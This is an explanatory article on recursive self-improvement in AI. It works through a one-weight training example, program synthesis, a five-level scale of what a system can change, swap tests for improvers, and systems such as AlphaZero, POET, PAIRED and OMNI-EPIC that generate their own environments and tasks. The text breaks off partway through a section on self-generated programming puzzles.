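# Levels of Recursive Self-Improvement in AI Systems and Whether Writing Code Is the Bottleneck

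## The parts of a learning system and the automatic writing of programs

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which a system makes lasting changes that also make it better at producing the next changes. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, described the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), long before any machine could try it. Good reasoned that a machine that could outdo every human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) reprints the paragraph and notes that many people have since questioned whether the explosion is certain. Good's deduction does show that the machine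 could design a better one, but not how much better, or whether the next round would gain as much. According to organism.earth's collection of his quotations, Good also thought it "more probable than not" that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, turned the argument into a design goal in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He gave the name "seed AI" to an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Such an AI would need a fair amount of general intelligence before it could benefit from these abilities, and Yudkowsky called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". The LessWrong wiki's entry *Seed AI* describes the mechanism as the system recursively rewriting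 its own source code without human help.

That picture fits a program written by hand, but it fits a neural network less well because most of what a trained network can do is stored in numbers that nobody wrote. Following one step of learning from start to finish helps show what "its own source code" could mean for such a system.

### One training step

One example is a network with a single weight, *w*, a number that training can adjust. The environment is a simulated room in which each notch on a heater's dial raises the temperature by 3 degrees. The task is to predict the rise at notch 2, and the simulator supplies the right answer, 6 degrees. The architecture, the network's structure, is one multiplication: output = *w* × input. Training starts from *w* = 1.

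1. The network computes its output: 1 × 2 = 2.
2. The loss function scores that output. A common choice is half the squared error, which gives ½ × (2 − 6)² = 8. Lower is better.
3. Next comes the gradient, the slope of the loss as *w* increases. For this loss it has a simple form, which *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) gives as "gradient = error × input". Here that is (2 − 6) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that raising *w* would lower the loss.
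4. The optimiser turns the gradient into a new weight. The standard rule, gradient descent, is: new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8.

The network now predicts 3.6, and the loss has dropped from 8 to 2.88. A second step moves the weight to 2.28. After ten steps it is 2.988, close to the room's true value of 3.

A real network has many layers of weights, and backpropagation carries the error at the output back to all of them. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that a forward pass computes the output, and a backward pass then uses the chain rule of calculus to find the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026) applies the same subtraction as before to each weight, but only after the backward pass has finished.

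### Which parts are source code

Here is the whole apparatus as a Python program, except for the loop that calls these functions and the calculation of the gradient.

```python
def room(dial):                  # environment
    return 3 * dial

def next_task():                 # task generator
    return 2

def network(w, x):               # architecture
    return w * x

def loss(output, target):        # loss function
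    return 0.5 * (output - target) ** 2

def optimiser(w, gradient):      # optimiser
    return w - 0.1 * gradient

w = 1.0                          # weight, before training
```

Each of the five functions is ordinary text, so a person or a program can edit it. Full-scale systems keep the same division. The PyTorch example in *Deep Learning, Machine Learning -- Digital Signal and Image Processing* (2024) updates all the weights with the single line `optimizer.step()`. Even small edits can change how the system learns. If the 0.1 in the optimiser is changed to 0.6, the first step moves the weight to 5.8, the second moves it to −0.92, and it never settles. If the 0.1 is kept but the squared error is replaced with the absolute error, the first step moves the weight only to 1.2.

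The weight is different because the program has to run to produce its useful value, 2.988. The file contains only the starting value, 1.0. A large model has billions of such numbers, with no comments explaining what each one does. A program can easily overwrite them, since they are stored in a file, but it is hard to know which numbers to change, and by how much, to get a particular new ability. The usual way to find out is to train the model.

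Training data complicates this a little. *Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates a model's training algorithm (its architecture, loss function, optimiser and settings) from its training data, and suggests that current models get most of their behaviour from the data. In the heater example, `room` and `next_task` produce the data, so editing those functions also changes the data. But when the data are text written by people, there is no such function to edit.

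A learning system that "rewrites its own source code" is therefore editing functions like these five, and the edit alone does not change the weights. The system has to train again, often from scratch, before it benefits. If the edit changes the architecture, the old weights may not fit the new one.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Ordinary training is the inner loop, which repeatedly changes *w* but leaves the functions fixed. An outer loop changes how training is done by editing a function, running the inner loop again, comparing the results and keeping the better version. For example, an outer loop might try four learning rates on the heater, with five training steps for each.

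| Learning rate | Weight after five steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.37 | 5.32 |
| 0.1 | 2.84 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 13.76 | 231.4 |

It keeps 0.25, which reaches the right weight in one step at notch 2. But training at notch 4 with the same rate triples the error at every step. The evaluator, the test or measure an outer loop uses to decide what to keep, missed this because it covered only notch 2.

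The improver is whatever proposes, tests and selects the changes. In the table, it is a list of four numbers and a rule for picking the lowest loss, and the search does not make it any better. The process is therefore a limited kind of self-improvement. In 2002 Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement by dividing the process into an improver and the "content base" it works on. On this account, human culture is weakly self-improving because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, while the brains doing the work stay much the same. A process is strongly self-improving if gains in the content base make the improver itself more intelligent.

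*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies self-changing software slightly differently. A computer virus that scrambles its own code to avoid detection modifies itself without improving. Software that tunes its parameters against a fixed measure does improve, but it usually runs into diminishing returns. Only software that improves its own ability to improve counts as recursive, and buying more memory doesn't qualify. Yampolskiy's example of a loop that looks recursive but stalls is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, working on its own code. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more, probably because a faster compiler finds the same optimisations as before, only sooner.

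The heater system would be recursive only if something it learned or changed made its next edit better. A one-weight temperature predictor cannot do that, but a system that writes programs might, because the five functions and the outer loop that edits them are all programs. The claim that writing code is the bottleneck for deep self-improvement is based on this reasoning.

### Program synthesis

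*Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) defines its subject as the task of automatically finding a program that does what the user wants, as expressed in a specification. The specification can be a logical formula, a set of examples or a score to beat. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses search to distinguish a synthesiser from a compiler. A compiler translates a description by fixed rules, while a synthesiser has to discover how to do the job. Solar-Lezama also treats machine learning as a special case of synthesis, in which the data serve as the specification and the program is chosen from a tightly prescribed set of functions. In the heater network, for example, the search space, which is the set of all candidates the system can reach, contains exactly the functions of the form *w* × input.

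Now suppose an input of 1 gives 2, 2 gives 5, and 3 gives 10. No single value of *w* fits all three pairs, since the first requires 2 and the second requires 2.5. More training won't fix this because the architecture is wrong. A person or a program has to write a different formula.

The oldest way to automate the writing of programs is enumeration. *Program Synthesis using Conflict-Driven Learning* (Feng, Martins and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual version, which goes through the programs of a small language in order of some measure, lowest first, and returns the first that meets the specification. A simple example is a language with two operands, x and 1, and two operations, + and ×, where programs are ordered by their number of operands.

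- With one operand there are two programs. Both return 1 for the first input, where the example requires 2.
- With two operands, x + 1 and x + x get the first pair right and miss the second, giving 3 and 4 where the answer is 5. The program x × x already misses the first. The others fail as well.
- With three operands the search reaches x × x + 1, which returns 2, 5 and 10, and it stops.

If every ordering and bracketing counts separately, there are 2 programs with one operand, 8 with two and 64 with three, so the answer turns up within the first 74. With ten operands there are about 2.5 billion. Many of these are duplicates, such as x + 1 and 1 + x, and much of the work in a good enumerator goes into skipping them, but the growth is still exponential. Designers therefore kept their languages small. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) has a toy language with an if-then-else, which is enough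 to find a program that adds two numbers unless they are equal, in which case it returns 0. Each construct like this increases both the range of programs the search can express and the number it must check.

Language models changed the trade-off. The method is still guess and check, but the guesses are far better. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) describes the shift from hand-made languages to models that write general-purpose code such as Python. The model receives the three pairs in its prompt and produces candidate programs, and ordinary code runs each candidate on the pairs. If the first proposal is `3*x - 1`, it returns 2, 5 and 8, so it fails on the last pair. The failure can go back into the prompt, and the next proposal might be `x*x + 1`, which passes.

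Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, measured how much better trained models do than enumerators. The models they had trained for the purpose almost never wrote a correct program on the first try and needed tens or hundreds of samples, which is still a tiny fraction of what an enumerator would have to cover. Those sample counts come from 2024 models and are out of date, but the paper's finding about what makes a problem difficult is still useful. An enumerator struggles with long programs, whereas for these models length was a poor guide to difficulty, and the computation a problem needed rose with how improbable the model rated the solution after reading the examples. A short program that looks strange given the examples can therefore be harder to find than a long one that looks natural.

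Neither method guarantees that the program it finds is the one the user wanted. The formula x × x + 1 + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also fits all three pairs, and so does a lookup table that stores the three answers and crashes on any other input. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) starts from the fact that infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples. A small language helps because most of the unwanted programs either can't be written in it or are long. Python can express all of them, so they have to be ranked some other way, and Chan and Cotterell use the language model's probabilities.

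Their algorithm samples many programs and groups those that behave alike on a set of test inputs. It then asks for the correct output on the input expected to reduce the uncertainty most, and stops when one group holds more than half the probability. In the example above, asking about input 4 would separate the candidates, which give 17, 23 and a crash. If the right group starts with probability *p* and every answer provides at least γ bits of information, the number of questions is at most (1/γ) × log₂(1/(2*p*)), rounded down, plus one. For example, if *p* is 1/16 and each answer provides one bit, the algorithm needs at most four questions.

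The method can still stop on a wrong group if that group began with more probability and no question has ruled it out. On a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions, the method raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a model that chose its own questions, but one of the six models, Ministral-8B, did worse with it. All six were overconfident, in that the group they gave the most probability at the start was right much less often than that probability implied. These were open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, so the degree of overconfidence could be quite different in frontier models.

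Checking a candidate in these examples takes a fraction of a second. When the search is for an optimiser or a loss function, checking a candidate requires running the inner loop, which can take days for a large network.

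## How to place a system on the scale

An outer loop can edit any of the heater program's five functions, and a five-part scale puts them in order. The scale is unofficial, but it is a convenient way to sort published work.

1. Environment: `room`, or in general the world or simulator and its rules.
2. Task: `next_task`, or in general a particular problem set in that world.
3. Architecture: `network`.
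4. Optimiser: `optimiser`.
5. Loss function: `loss`.

A change is deeper the further it is from the data and the closer it is to the learning rule. A new loss function is therefore a deeper change than a new task. A new task gives the network different examples but doesn't change how it learns from them, while a new loss function changes how every later example updates the weights, whatever the task.

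Depth measures neither the size of a change's effect nor its difficulty. A learning rate of 0.6 keeps the heater's weight from ever settling, whereas switching to the absolute error, one level deeper, only changes the weight after ten steps from 2.988 to 3. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) considered it harder to automate the creation of learning environments than the design of architectures or learning algorithms, although environments are at the shallow end of this scale.

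### Where the order is debatable

The environment is arguably deeper than the task, because editing `room` changes the right answer at every notch, while editing `next_task` changes only which notch comes up.

The optimiser and the loss function are also less distinct than they look, because the same change in behaviour can come from level four or level five. Multiplying the loss by 6 multiplies the gradient by 6, so a heater with six times the loss and a learning rate of 0.1 trains exactly like one with the original loss and a learning rate of 0.6.

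Clune had a similar problem when sorting the building blocks of AI. A spatial transformer shifts or rotates an image inside a network. Designers can build it into the architecture, but a recurrent network, which feeds its output back into itself, might learn to do the same job without changing its structure. The right environment might also encourage the network to learn this.

Weights and harnesses have no level on the scale. Training changes the weights no matter which function someone has edited. The harness is the ordinary code that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. It is separate from the training functions, and several well-known self-modifying agents edit only the harness.

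The broad division is therefore more reliable than the exact rank. The environment and task determine the system's experience, while the architecture, optimiser and loss function determine what it learns from that experience.

### Four questions for an assessor

The level describes only the part that changed. To judge a claim of self-improvement, an assessor needs to ask four things:

1. Which part changes?
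2. Who or what is the improver?
3. Does the change persist?
4. Does it make the next change easier to find?

A paper's title can mislead readers about which part of the system changes. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines 114 studies of self-improving systems. One of them, HELIX, has the co-evolution of model and harness in its title, but lists among its limitations that the researchers did not train an updated model.

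The improver is often a mix of software and people. For example, a language model may propose an edit, a test suite may score it, and a person may decide whether to keep it. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) sets a strict standard, calling a learning loop autonomous only if it runs without human intervention. For most purposes, listing the steps that people still carry out is more useful.

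To check persistence, an assessor can reset the system and give it a new task. A model that revises a draft has a better draft, but it is no better prepared for the next question. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses this kind of reset in a ladder of evidence:

- L0: the system adapts during one attempt and loses the adaptation at the reset.
- L1: the gain survives into later, independent attempts.
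- L2: the system revises its own process of updating, and later updates follow the revised process.
- L3: the revised process produces larger gains than the old one, from the same start and with matched resources.

The ladder rightly has no level for depth, because depth does not determine whether the next change is easier to find. Suppose the heater's outer loop picks a new loss function from a list of four. This is the deepest change on the scale, but it does not improve the list. Suppose instead that a coding agent adds a tool to its harness that shows why its earlier edits failed. This change has no level on the scale, but it makes the agent's next edit more likely to work.

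### The improver as a formula

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey from November 2026, write the process in one line:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

The subscript *k* is the version number. X is the target, which is what the process modifies. Φ is the feedback, the information about how well the current version works. I is the improver, which takes the target and the feedback and returns the next version of the target. In the heater's search, X is the learning rate, Φ is the four losses, and I is the list of rates with its selection rule.

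The target X can be an answer, a model, a harness or an environment, and in each case the improver I can stay the same however good X becomes. The process is recursive only if the improver is also a target, so that Iₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Iₖ; Φₖ), and the system uses the new improver in later rounds.

The formula helps explain why deep changes can look recursive when they aren't. In ordinary training, the weights are the target and the optimiser is part of the improver, so editing the optimiser changes an improver, but only that of the inner loop. A language model that designs a better optimiser for a small image classifier does not get better at designing optimisers. The process is recursive only if the new optimiser is then used to train the model that designs optimisers.

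Even when a system edits its own improver, a rising score does not show that the new improver is better than the old one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver would raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If the earlier improver worked on A and the later one on B, the later one would look far better, although the two are equally good.

A swap test gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compares the systems they produce. In a swap test of MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to one copy of a released system, and the updated improver added 7.2 to another. Another test compared an agent discovered by AIDE², a system that automates AI research, with one designed by people. After three runs each, the scores were 0.780 and 0.782, too close to tell which agent was better.

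Such tests are rare. The audit found 26 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement and claimed to have produced a better improver. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four used the same starting point and a matched budget. The audit covers only public papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, so it provides little evidence about the tests laboratories run internally.

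### What the published taxonomies leave out

Yampolskiy's three grades (self-modification, improvement and recursive improvement) concern whether a system gets better at improving, not which part of it changes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, put neural architecture search, the automatic design of networks, in the middle grade, although it works at level three of the five-part scale. They put virtually all current language-model agents in the same grade, and add four layers of modification to distinguish them: prompt, memory, weights and harness code.

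Yampolskiy's top grade also requires improvements to become more substantial over time, which a swap test does not require. MetaRSI's updated improver beat the original, but Liu and colleagues note that the gains shrank from round to round with both improvers. MetaRSI therefore passes the swap test but falls short of Yampolskiy's top grade.

Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, divides an AI into four levels, which are, from bottom to top, hardware, learning, code and goals. Together they contain around 30 sublevels. Turchin expects diminishing returns at each level but thinks the gains could multiply across levels, in which case many modest improvements might produce a mild superintelligence without any recursion.

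Turchin's scheme includes several things that the five-part scale omits, such as faster chips, money and extra copies of the AI. It is less precise about training. It counts both new data and new practice problems as learning, treats the choice of a network's architecture as rewriting code, and has no separate category for the optimiser. Its goal level also differs from the loss function, which scores outputs during training, while Turchin's goals are the ones the AI pursues when it acts. Turchin uses "recursive" loosely, for any series of self-improvements in which later steps use the results of earlier ones, and calls an increase in the ability to improve "meta-improving".

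Clune's three pillars come closest to the five-part scale. They are the automatic design of architectures and learning algorithms, and the automatic generation of learning environments. The five-part scale splits learning algorithms into optimiser and loss function, and splits environments into environment and task. But Clune was proposing a way to produce general AI, not a test for recursion, and the pillars leave open whether the outer process itself improves. It may not need to, since Clune's evidence that the approach can work is Darwinian evolution, a "remarkably unintelligent algorithm" that eventually produced the human mind.

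Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers by what the system improves. They counted 393 on behaviour in deployment, 340 on training, 318 on the evaluator and 139 on AI research itself, with the other 60 on theory, limits and safety. They also distinguish three degrees of loop closure:

- Human in the loop: a person reviews each change.
- Human on the loop: an automatic signal guides the changes, while people audit the results and control deployment.
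- Closed loop: the system generates, validates and applies changes without human review.

Nearly all the papers were in the middle category. Of these taxonomies, this one shows most clearly how much people still do, and unlike the five-part scale, it has a category for the evaluator. Its weakness is that it can put a new architecture and a new optimiser in the same category, AI research. Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge two other omissions. Their categories take the objective as given, so they cannot show whether the evaluator still measures the right thing. The categories also record separate improvements, not the history of one system that improves its outputs, then its evaluator, then its research methods.

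Liu and colleagues' taxonomy lists the improver as a target and sorts feedback by source: people, the environment, AI judges, or a feedback mechanism that itself evolves. But it treats tasks as part of the environment and has no separate entries for architecture, optimiser or loss function.

### The dispute over the name

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions of recursive self-improvement and related terms from 1965 to June 2026. Two of the most recent come from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. His "maximalist" definition is an AI that can autonomously design its own successor, and his "prosaic" definition is a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories.

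In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, two researchers describe a range of definitions of recursive self-improvement. Some writers count any feedback from a model's capabilities to its improvement. Others require feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises, and others require full autonomy. The researchers avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and measure the strength of the feedback instead. Defining it as a loop of lasting changes that make the system better at producing the next ones falls between these definitions, because this requires more than just any feedback, but the growth rate need not rise and people may still take part.

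People also disagree about whether recursive self-improvement requires an AI to edit itself. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen argues that AI systems doing AI research are importantly different from an AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on, which is what Yudkowsky meant by the term in 2008. Automated researchers might mostly curate data, tune parameters and improve training environments, as human researchers do, without any special insight into how a trained network works. In Lermen's example, a model that understood its own workings could notice that its working memory was too small and enlarge it directly, while an automated researcher could notice the same problem without knowing how to fix it. Lermen thinks direct self-editing would very likely lead to a fast takeoff, a rapid rise to superhuman ability. Lermen is less sure that automated research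 would, but still expects it to speed up progress substantially.

Others draw similar distinctions. Yampolskiy called self-improvement "direct" if the system makes all the modifications itself and "indirect" if it works with people or other AI systems. *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI*, a forum post, separates an AI that modifies its own thinking from AIs that do ordinary research on AI. According to the post, people can monitor the research more easily because information passes between the AIs through external channels. One commenter doubted the distinction because a model that examines its own reasoning still runs on the same mechanism until someone trains it further.

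Another post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, uses "easy" for AI researchers replacing human ones and "hard" for a model that changes its own architecture but keeps its memories and goals. A reply instead describes a continuum and suggests that the coding agent Claude Code writing most of the code for its own improvements could be an early, partial case.

The distinction matters for forecasts because it affects how quickly the improver gets results and how well it understands what it is changing. It does not determine depth, since an automated researcher can edit any of the five functions, while a model that directly edited its own weights would edit none of them.

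### AlphaZero and four later systems

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program from 2017 that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to look ahead and choose a move. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that it better predicts the search's choices and the results of the games.

AlphaZero changes its weights and, in a limited sense, its task. The network plays against itself, so winning gets harder as it improves. But the rules of each game stay the same, the system never sets itself a new kind of goal, and DeepMind's researchers chose the architecture, optimiser and loss function in advance. An assessor who counted the opponent as part of the environment would place AlphaZero one level shallower.

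In self-play, the improver is a training program that people wrote. Turchin describes self-play as two AIs plus "some kind of not-so-intelligent agent" that arranges the games and updates the networks. No person has to review the updates, so the loop is closed in Chen, Wang and Qu's sense, even though the improver never changes. The updates persist because the new weights carry over to later games.

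It is harder to tell whether each change makes the next one easier to find, and people disagreed about this in the comments on the introspection post. One commenter counted self-play as recursive self-improvement because it is a feedback loop with no external source of training data. The post's author replied that self-play is just a way to generate data, and that using the data only to update weights does not count.

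In the formula, the weights are X, the games and their results are Φ, and the training program is I. Better weights produce better games, so X improves Φ, and this is the feedback the first commenter had in mind. But nothing improves I. In a swap test, the training program from the last hour would do no better than the one from the first hour, because they are the same program. A strong network could probably help a beginner learn faster by supplying better games, but this would improve the feedback rather than the improver. AlphaZero is therefore at level two, with a fixed improver and lasting changes, and is not recursive in the strict sense. Turchin reached the same conclusion, citing AlphaZero as evidence that learning alone can produce superhuman performance "without recursion".

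The table places four later systems in the same way. The entry for autoresearch follows Bhavsar's description in *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The Darwin Gödel Machine's last entry is uncertain because its developers compared a changing improver with a frozen one over whole runs, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng do not count as a swap test.

| System | Part that changes | Improver | Persists? | Next change easier to find? |
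|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, a language model that sets itself problems | Task | A fixed training program, with the model writing the problems | Yes, in the weights | Partly: training also updates the model as a problem writer |
| autoresearch, which edits a small model's training script | Architecture and other training code | A separate coding agent | Yes, in the script | No: the small model does not propose the edits |
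| DiscoRL, which learns a rule for training other agents | Loss function | A fixed outer training process | Yes, in the learned rule | No: the outer process stays the same |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code | Harness, which has no level on the scale | The agent, within a fixed outer search | Yes, in an archive of versions | Possibly: edited agents make later edits, but a swap test is missing |

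## Systems that make their own environments and tasks

Once the heater's weight reaches 3, the network can learn nothing more from `room`, whichever notch `next_task` picks. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that a version of this problem now holds back AI in general. In their view, large models with standard architectures have shifted the bottleneck from how to train a model to how to find data worth training on. A simulator with adjustable settings only postpones the problem, because its settings can't take the learner outside the domain its designers built. An environment far beyond the learner's ability doesn't help either, since an agent that always fails gets little information about what to change. They propose an outer loop that keeps searching for new data at the edge of what the learner can do, and an inner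 loop that trains on that data. This is a position paper, so the evidence that such loops work has to come from systems that change their own environments or tasks.

### POET

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. It describes each course with a short list of numbers: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and surface roughness. Each course has its own agent, a small neural network that controls the walker's legs. The agent earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved if the agent reaches the end with at least 230 points.

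POET starts with one flat course and one untrained agent, then repeats four steps:

1. **Train.** Each agent practises on its own course. The optimiser tries random variations of the weights and shifts them towards the variations that score well.
2. **Mutate.** Once an agent scores 200 or more, its course can have offspring. POET copies the course's numbers and randomly raises or lowers some of them, for example by 0.4 for gap width.
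3. **Filter.** POET tests an agent on each new course. It discards the course as too hard if the score is below 50 and as too easy if the score is above 300. Among the rest, the most novel courses get priority.
4. **Transfer.** At intervals, POET tries agents from other courses on each course. If one of them beats the course's own agent, a copy of it takes over.

The lower threshold is deliberately far below 230 so that POET also keeps courses that its agents currently fail but could probably learn. An earlier algorithm, minimal criterion coevolution, kept a maze only if some current agent could solve it.

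To test whether the route mattered, the researchers took three courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new agents on each from scratch with the same optimiser. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on the course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. These agents typically walked up to a difficult obstacle and stood still, which avoids the penalty for falling. A control that raised the difficulty gradually towards the same courses also failed. The comparison favours POET somewhat, because it uses only courses POET had already solved, and it doesn't show that POET could solve an arbitrary hard course. But the network and optimiser were the same, so the sequence of environments and the transfers between them account for the difference.

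POET is at level one of the scale, with a fixed improver. Its mutation rule stays the same no matter how well the walkers learn to walk.

### Choosing environments by regret

People had to pick POET's thresholds of 50 and 300 for one particular walker. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used a second agent to judge difficulty instead. In their system, PAIRED, a network called the adversary sets an environment's free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Two agents then attempt the maze: the protagonist, which is the one the researchers want to train, and the antagonist, which is on the adversary's side. The adversary's score is an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

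regret = antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward

Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 point. The regret is 0 in a maze with no route to the goal, where both agents get 0, and in an easy maze, where both get 1. If the antagonist always succeeds and the protagonist succeeds a quarter of the time, the regret is 0.75. The adversary therefore gains most from mazes that are difficult but possible. If its score depended only on the protagonist's failures, it would wall off the goal, and in the experiments adversaries with that objective did make impossible mazes.

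Regret compares an agent with the best possible agent, but PAIRED uses the antagonist in its place. If neither agent can solve a maze, PAIRED gives the maze a regret of 0, even if a route exists.

Even when regret is measured exactly, training can stall. Suppose the goal is behind one of two identical doors and the agent can't tell which. It has to guess, so on average it will do worse than an agent that goes to the right door. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that an adversary can end up choosing only environments like this, where no training will reduce the regret, although the agent could still improve in other environments.

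The estimates people use in practice have a different fault. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that these estimates track the agent's success rate rather than its regret, so agents spend much of their training on environments they have already mastered. They propose training instead on environments that the agent solves sometimes but not always. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) gives the usual measure, called learnability, as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. Learnability is 0 for an environment the agent never or always solves and 0.25 for one it solves half the time. Calculating it requires no second agent and no knowledge of the best possible result. Training methods in which language models write their own tasks use very similar formulas.

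### From a list of numbers to a program

POET and PAIRED both need a person to list the parameters first. POET can make stumps taller and gaps wider, but no setting of its five types of parameter produces a ball, a door or a moving bridge. A much longer list helps only for a while. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) discuss AdA, an agent that trained in a simulator with 25 billion possible task variants. Its gain in new abilities began to level off after about a month, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network.

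*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) replaced the list with a program written by a language model. The model describes a new task in a sentence, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, and then writes the environment in Python, a form of program synthesis with the sentence as the specification. The code must include four functions, which set up the world, advance it by a step, calculate the reward and check whether the attempt is over. If the code fails to compile, the error message goes back to the model, which gets up to five tries.

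The model writes the reward function, which defines what the robot should achieve in this task. The loss function that turns rewards into changes to the weights stays the same, so writing the reward function does not bring the system to level five.

Once the code compiles, a language model compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. A simulated robot then trains on the task, starting from the weights of an agent that solved a similar one. Another function written by a model checks whether the robot succeeded. If it failed, the language model can revise the environment, for example by simplifying the world or changing the reward. Tasks the robot learns and tasks it ultimately fails both go into an archive that informs later proposals.

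In one run, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the filter rejected one as uninteresting. The archive clearly affected which tasks the system proposed next. After a robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing, and after another failed on an obstacle course, the system proposed one with fewer obstacles. When 50 people judged whether the robots had succeeded, they agreed with the success check 72.7% of the time, so a fair number of the archive's labels are probably wrong.

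Faldor and colleagues aim for what Clune calls "Darwin Completeness", the ability to generate any possible learning environment. Python can in principle express any environment that a computer can simulate, but OMNI-EPIC can't generate all of them because its code runs inside a single physics simulator. Most programs in this larger search space are useless, the same problem that enumerators had with rich languages. OMNI-EPIC narrows the search by using the language model to select tasks that people are likely to find interesting. Removing either the archive or the interestingness checks made its tasks significantly less varied.

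The robots get better at moving, but this doesn't make the language model better at writing environments. Its proposals improve only because the archive gives it more information.

### Environment synthesis in 2026

The learner is now often a language model too, and the environment is a small software system with a database and tools for reading and changing it. *BehaviorPilot* (2026) has a model write such an environment as four files in a fixed order: a specification, a data model, the data and the tools. It then runs automatic checks and repairs only the stage that failed. In *CrossEnv* (2026), a coding agent writes the missing tools and the system tests each one. A lookup tool has to return the right information and leave the data unchanged. If a tool deletes a record, a later query has to confirm that the record is gone. The coding agent repairs any tools that fail.

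Existing software is another source of environments. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), in Scale-SWE one agent builds the environment, a second writes the tests and a third writes the problem statement. Another system, CLI-Gym, has agents break environments to produce examples of errors.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) provides the strongest evidence on what makes these environments useful, by comparing verified and unverified versions of synthetic websites. In the unverified versions, only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed within a limited number of steps. Simple rules caught structural errors but missed workflow faults that made tasks impossible, and a single review by a language model also left many of these faults in place. Small agents learned little from the unverified sites because faults in the sites caused many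 of their failures. They learned more from verified sites, and the most when those sites also rewarded partial progress. The paper measured learning on other synthetic sites, so its results don't establish how much of the gain carries over to real ones.

*AutoGym* (2026) tries to prevent impossible tasks by planning the valid solutions before it builds the environment. The environment contains those solutions along with some distractions, and the success checks come from the same plan.

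An environment can pass all these tests and still be unrealistic. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) warns that synthetic environments may inherit the assumptions of the model that generated them, and combines these environments with systems that other people wrote independently. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) fits a formula that predicts performance from the mix of tools, data and tasks, which helps in deciding what to generate on a fixed budget. But the paper tests the formula on only one generation system, and notes that content a model writes from scratch lacks depth.

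A language model can also simulate the environment without code by describing what happens after each action. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) contrasts this with executable environments, whose outcomes a program can check, and assumes that researchers can now count on having a large pool of executable environments. At level one, then, writing the code no longer seems to be the bottleneck. It is harder to make sure that the environment works and resembles something worth learning.

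### Puzzles checked by an interpreter

Level two leaves the environment alone and changes the problems set in it. Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, used the Python interpreter as the environment and programming puzzles as the tasks. A puzzle is a function that returns `True` for a correct answer, and a solution is a function that produces one. Here is a simple example:

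```python
def f(n: int):       # puzzle
    return 7 * n == 5271

def g():             # solution
    return 5271 // 7
```

Nobody has to supply the answer, 753, because running `f(g())` shows whether the solution is right. The system repeats four steps:

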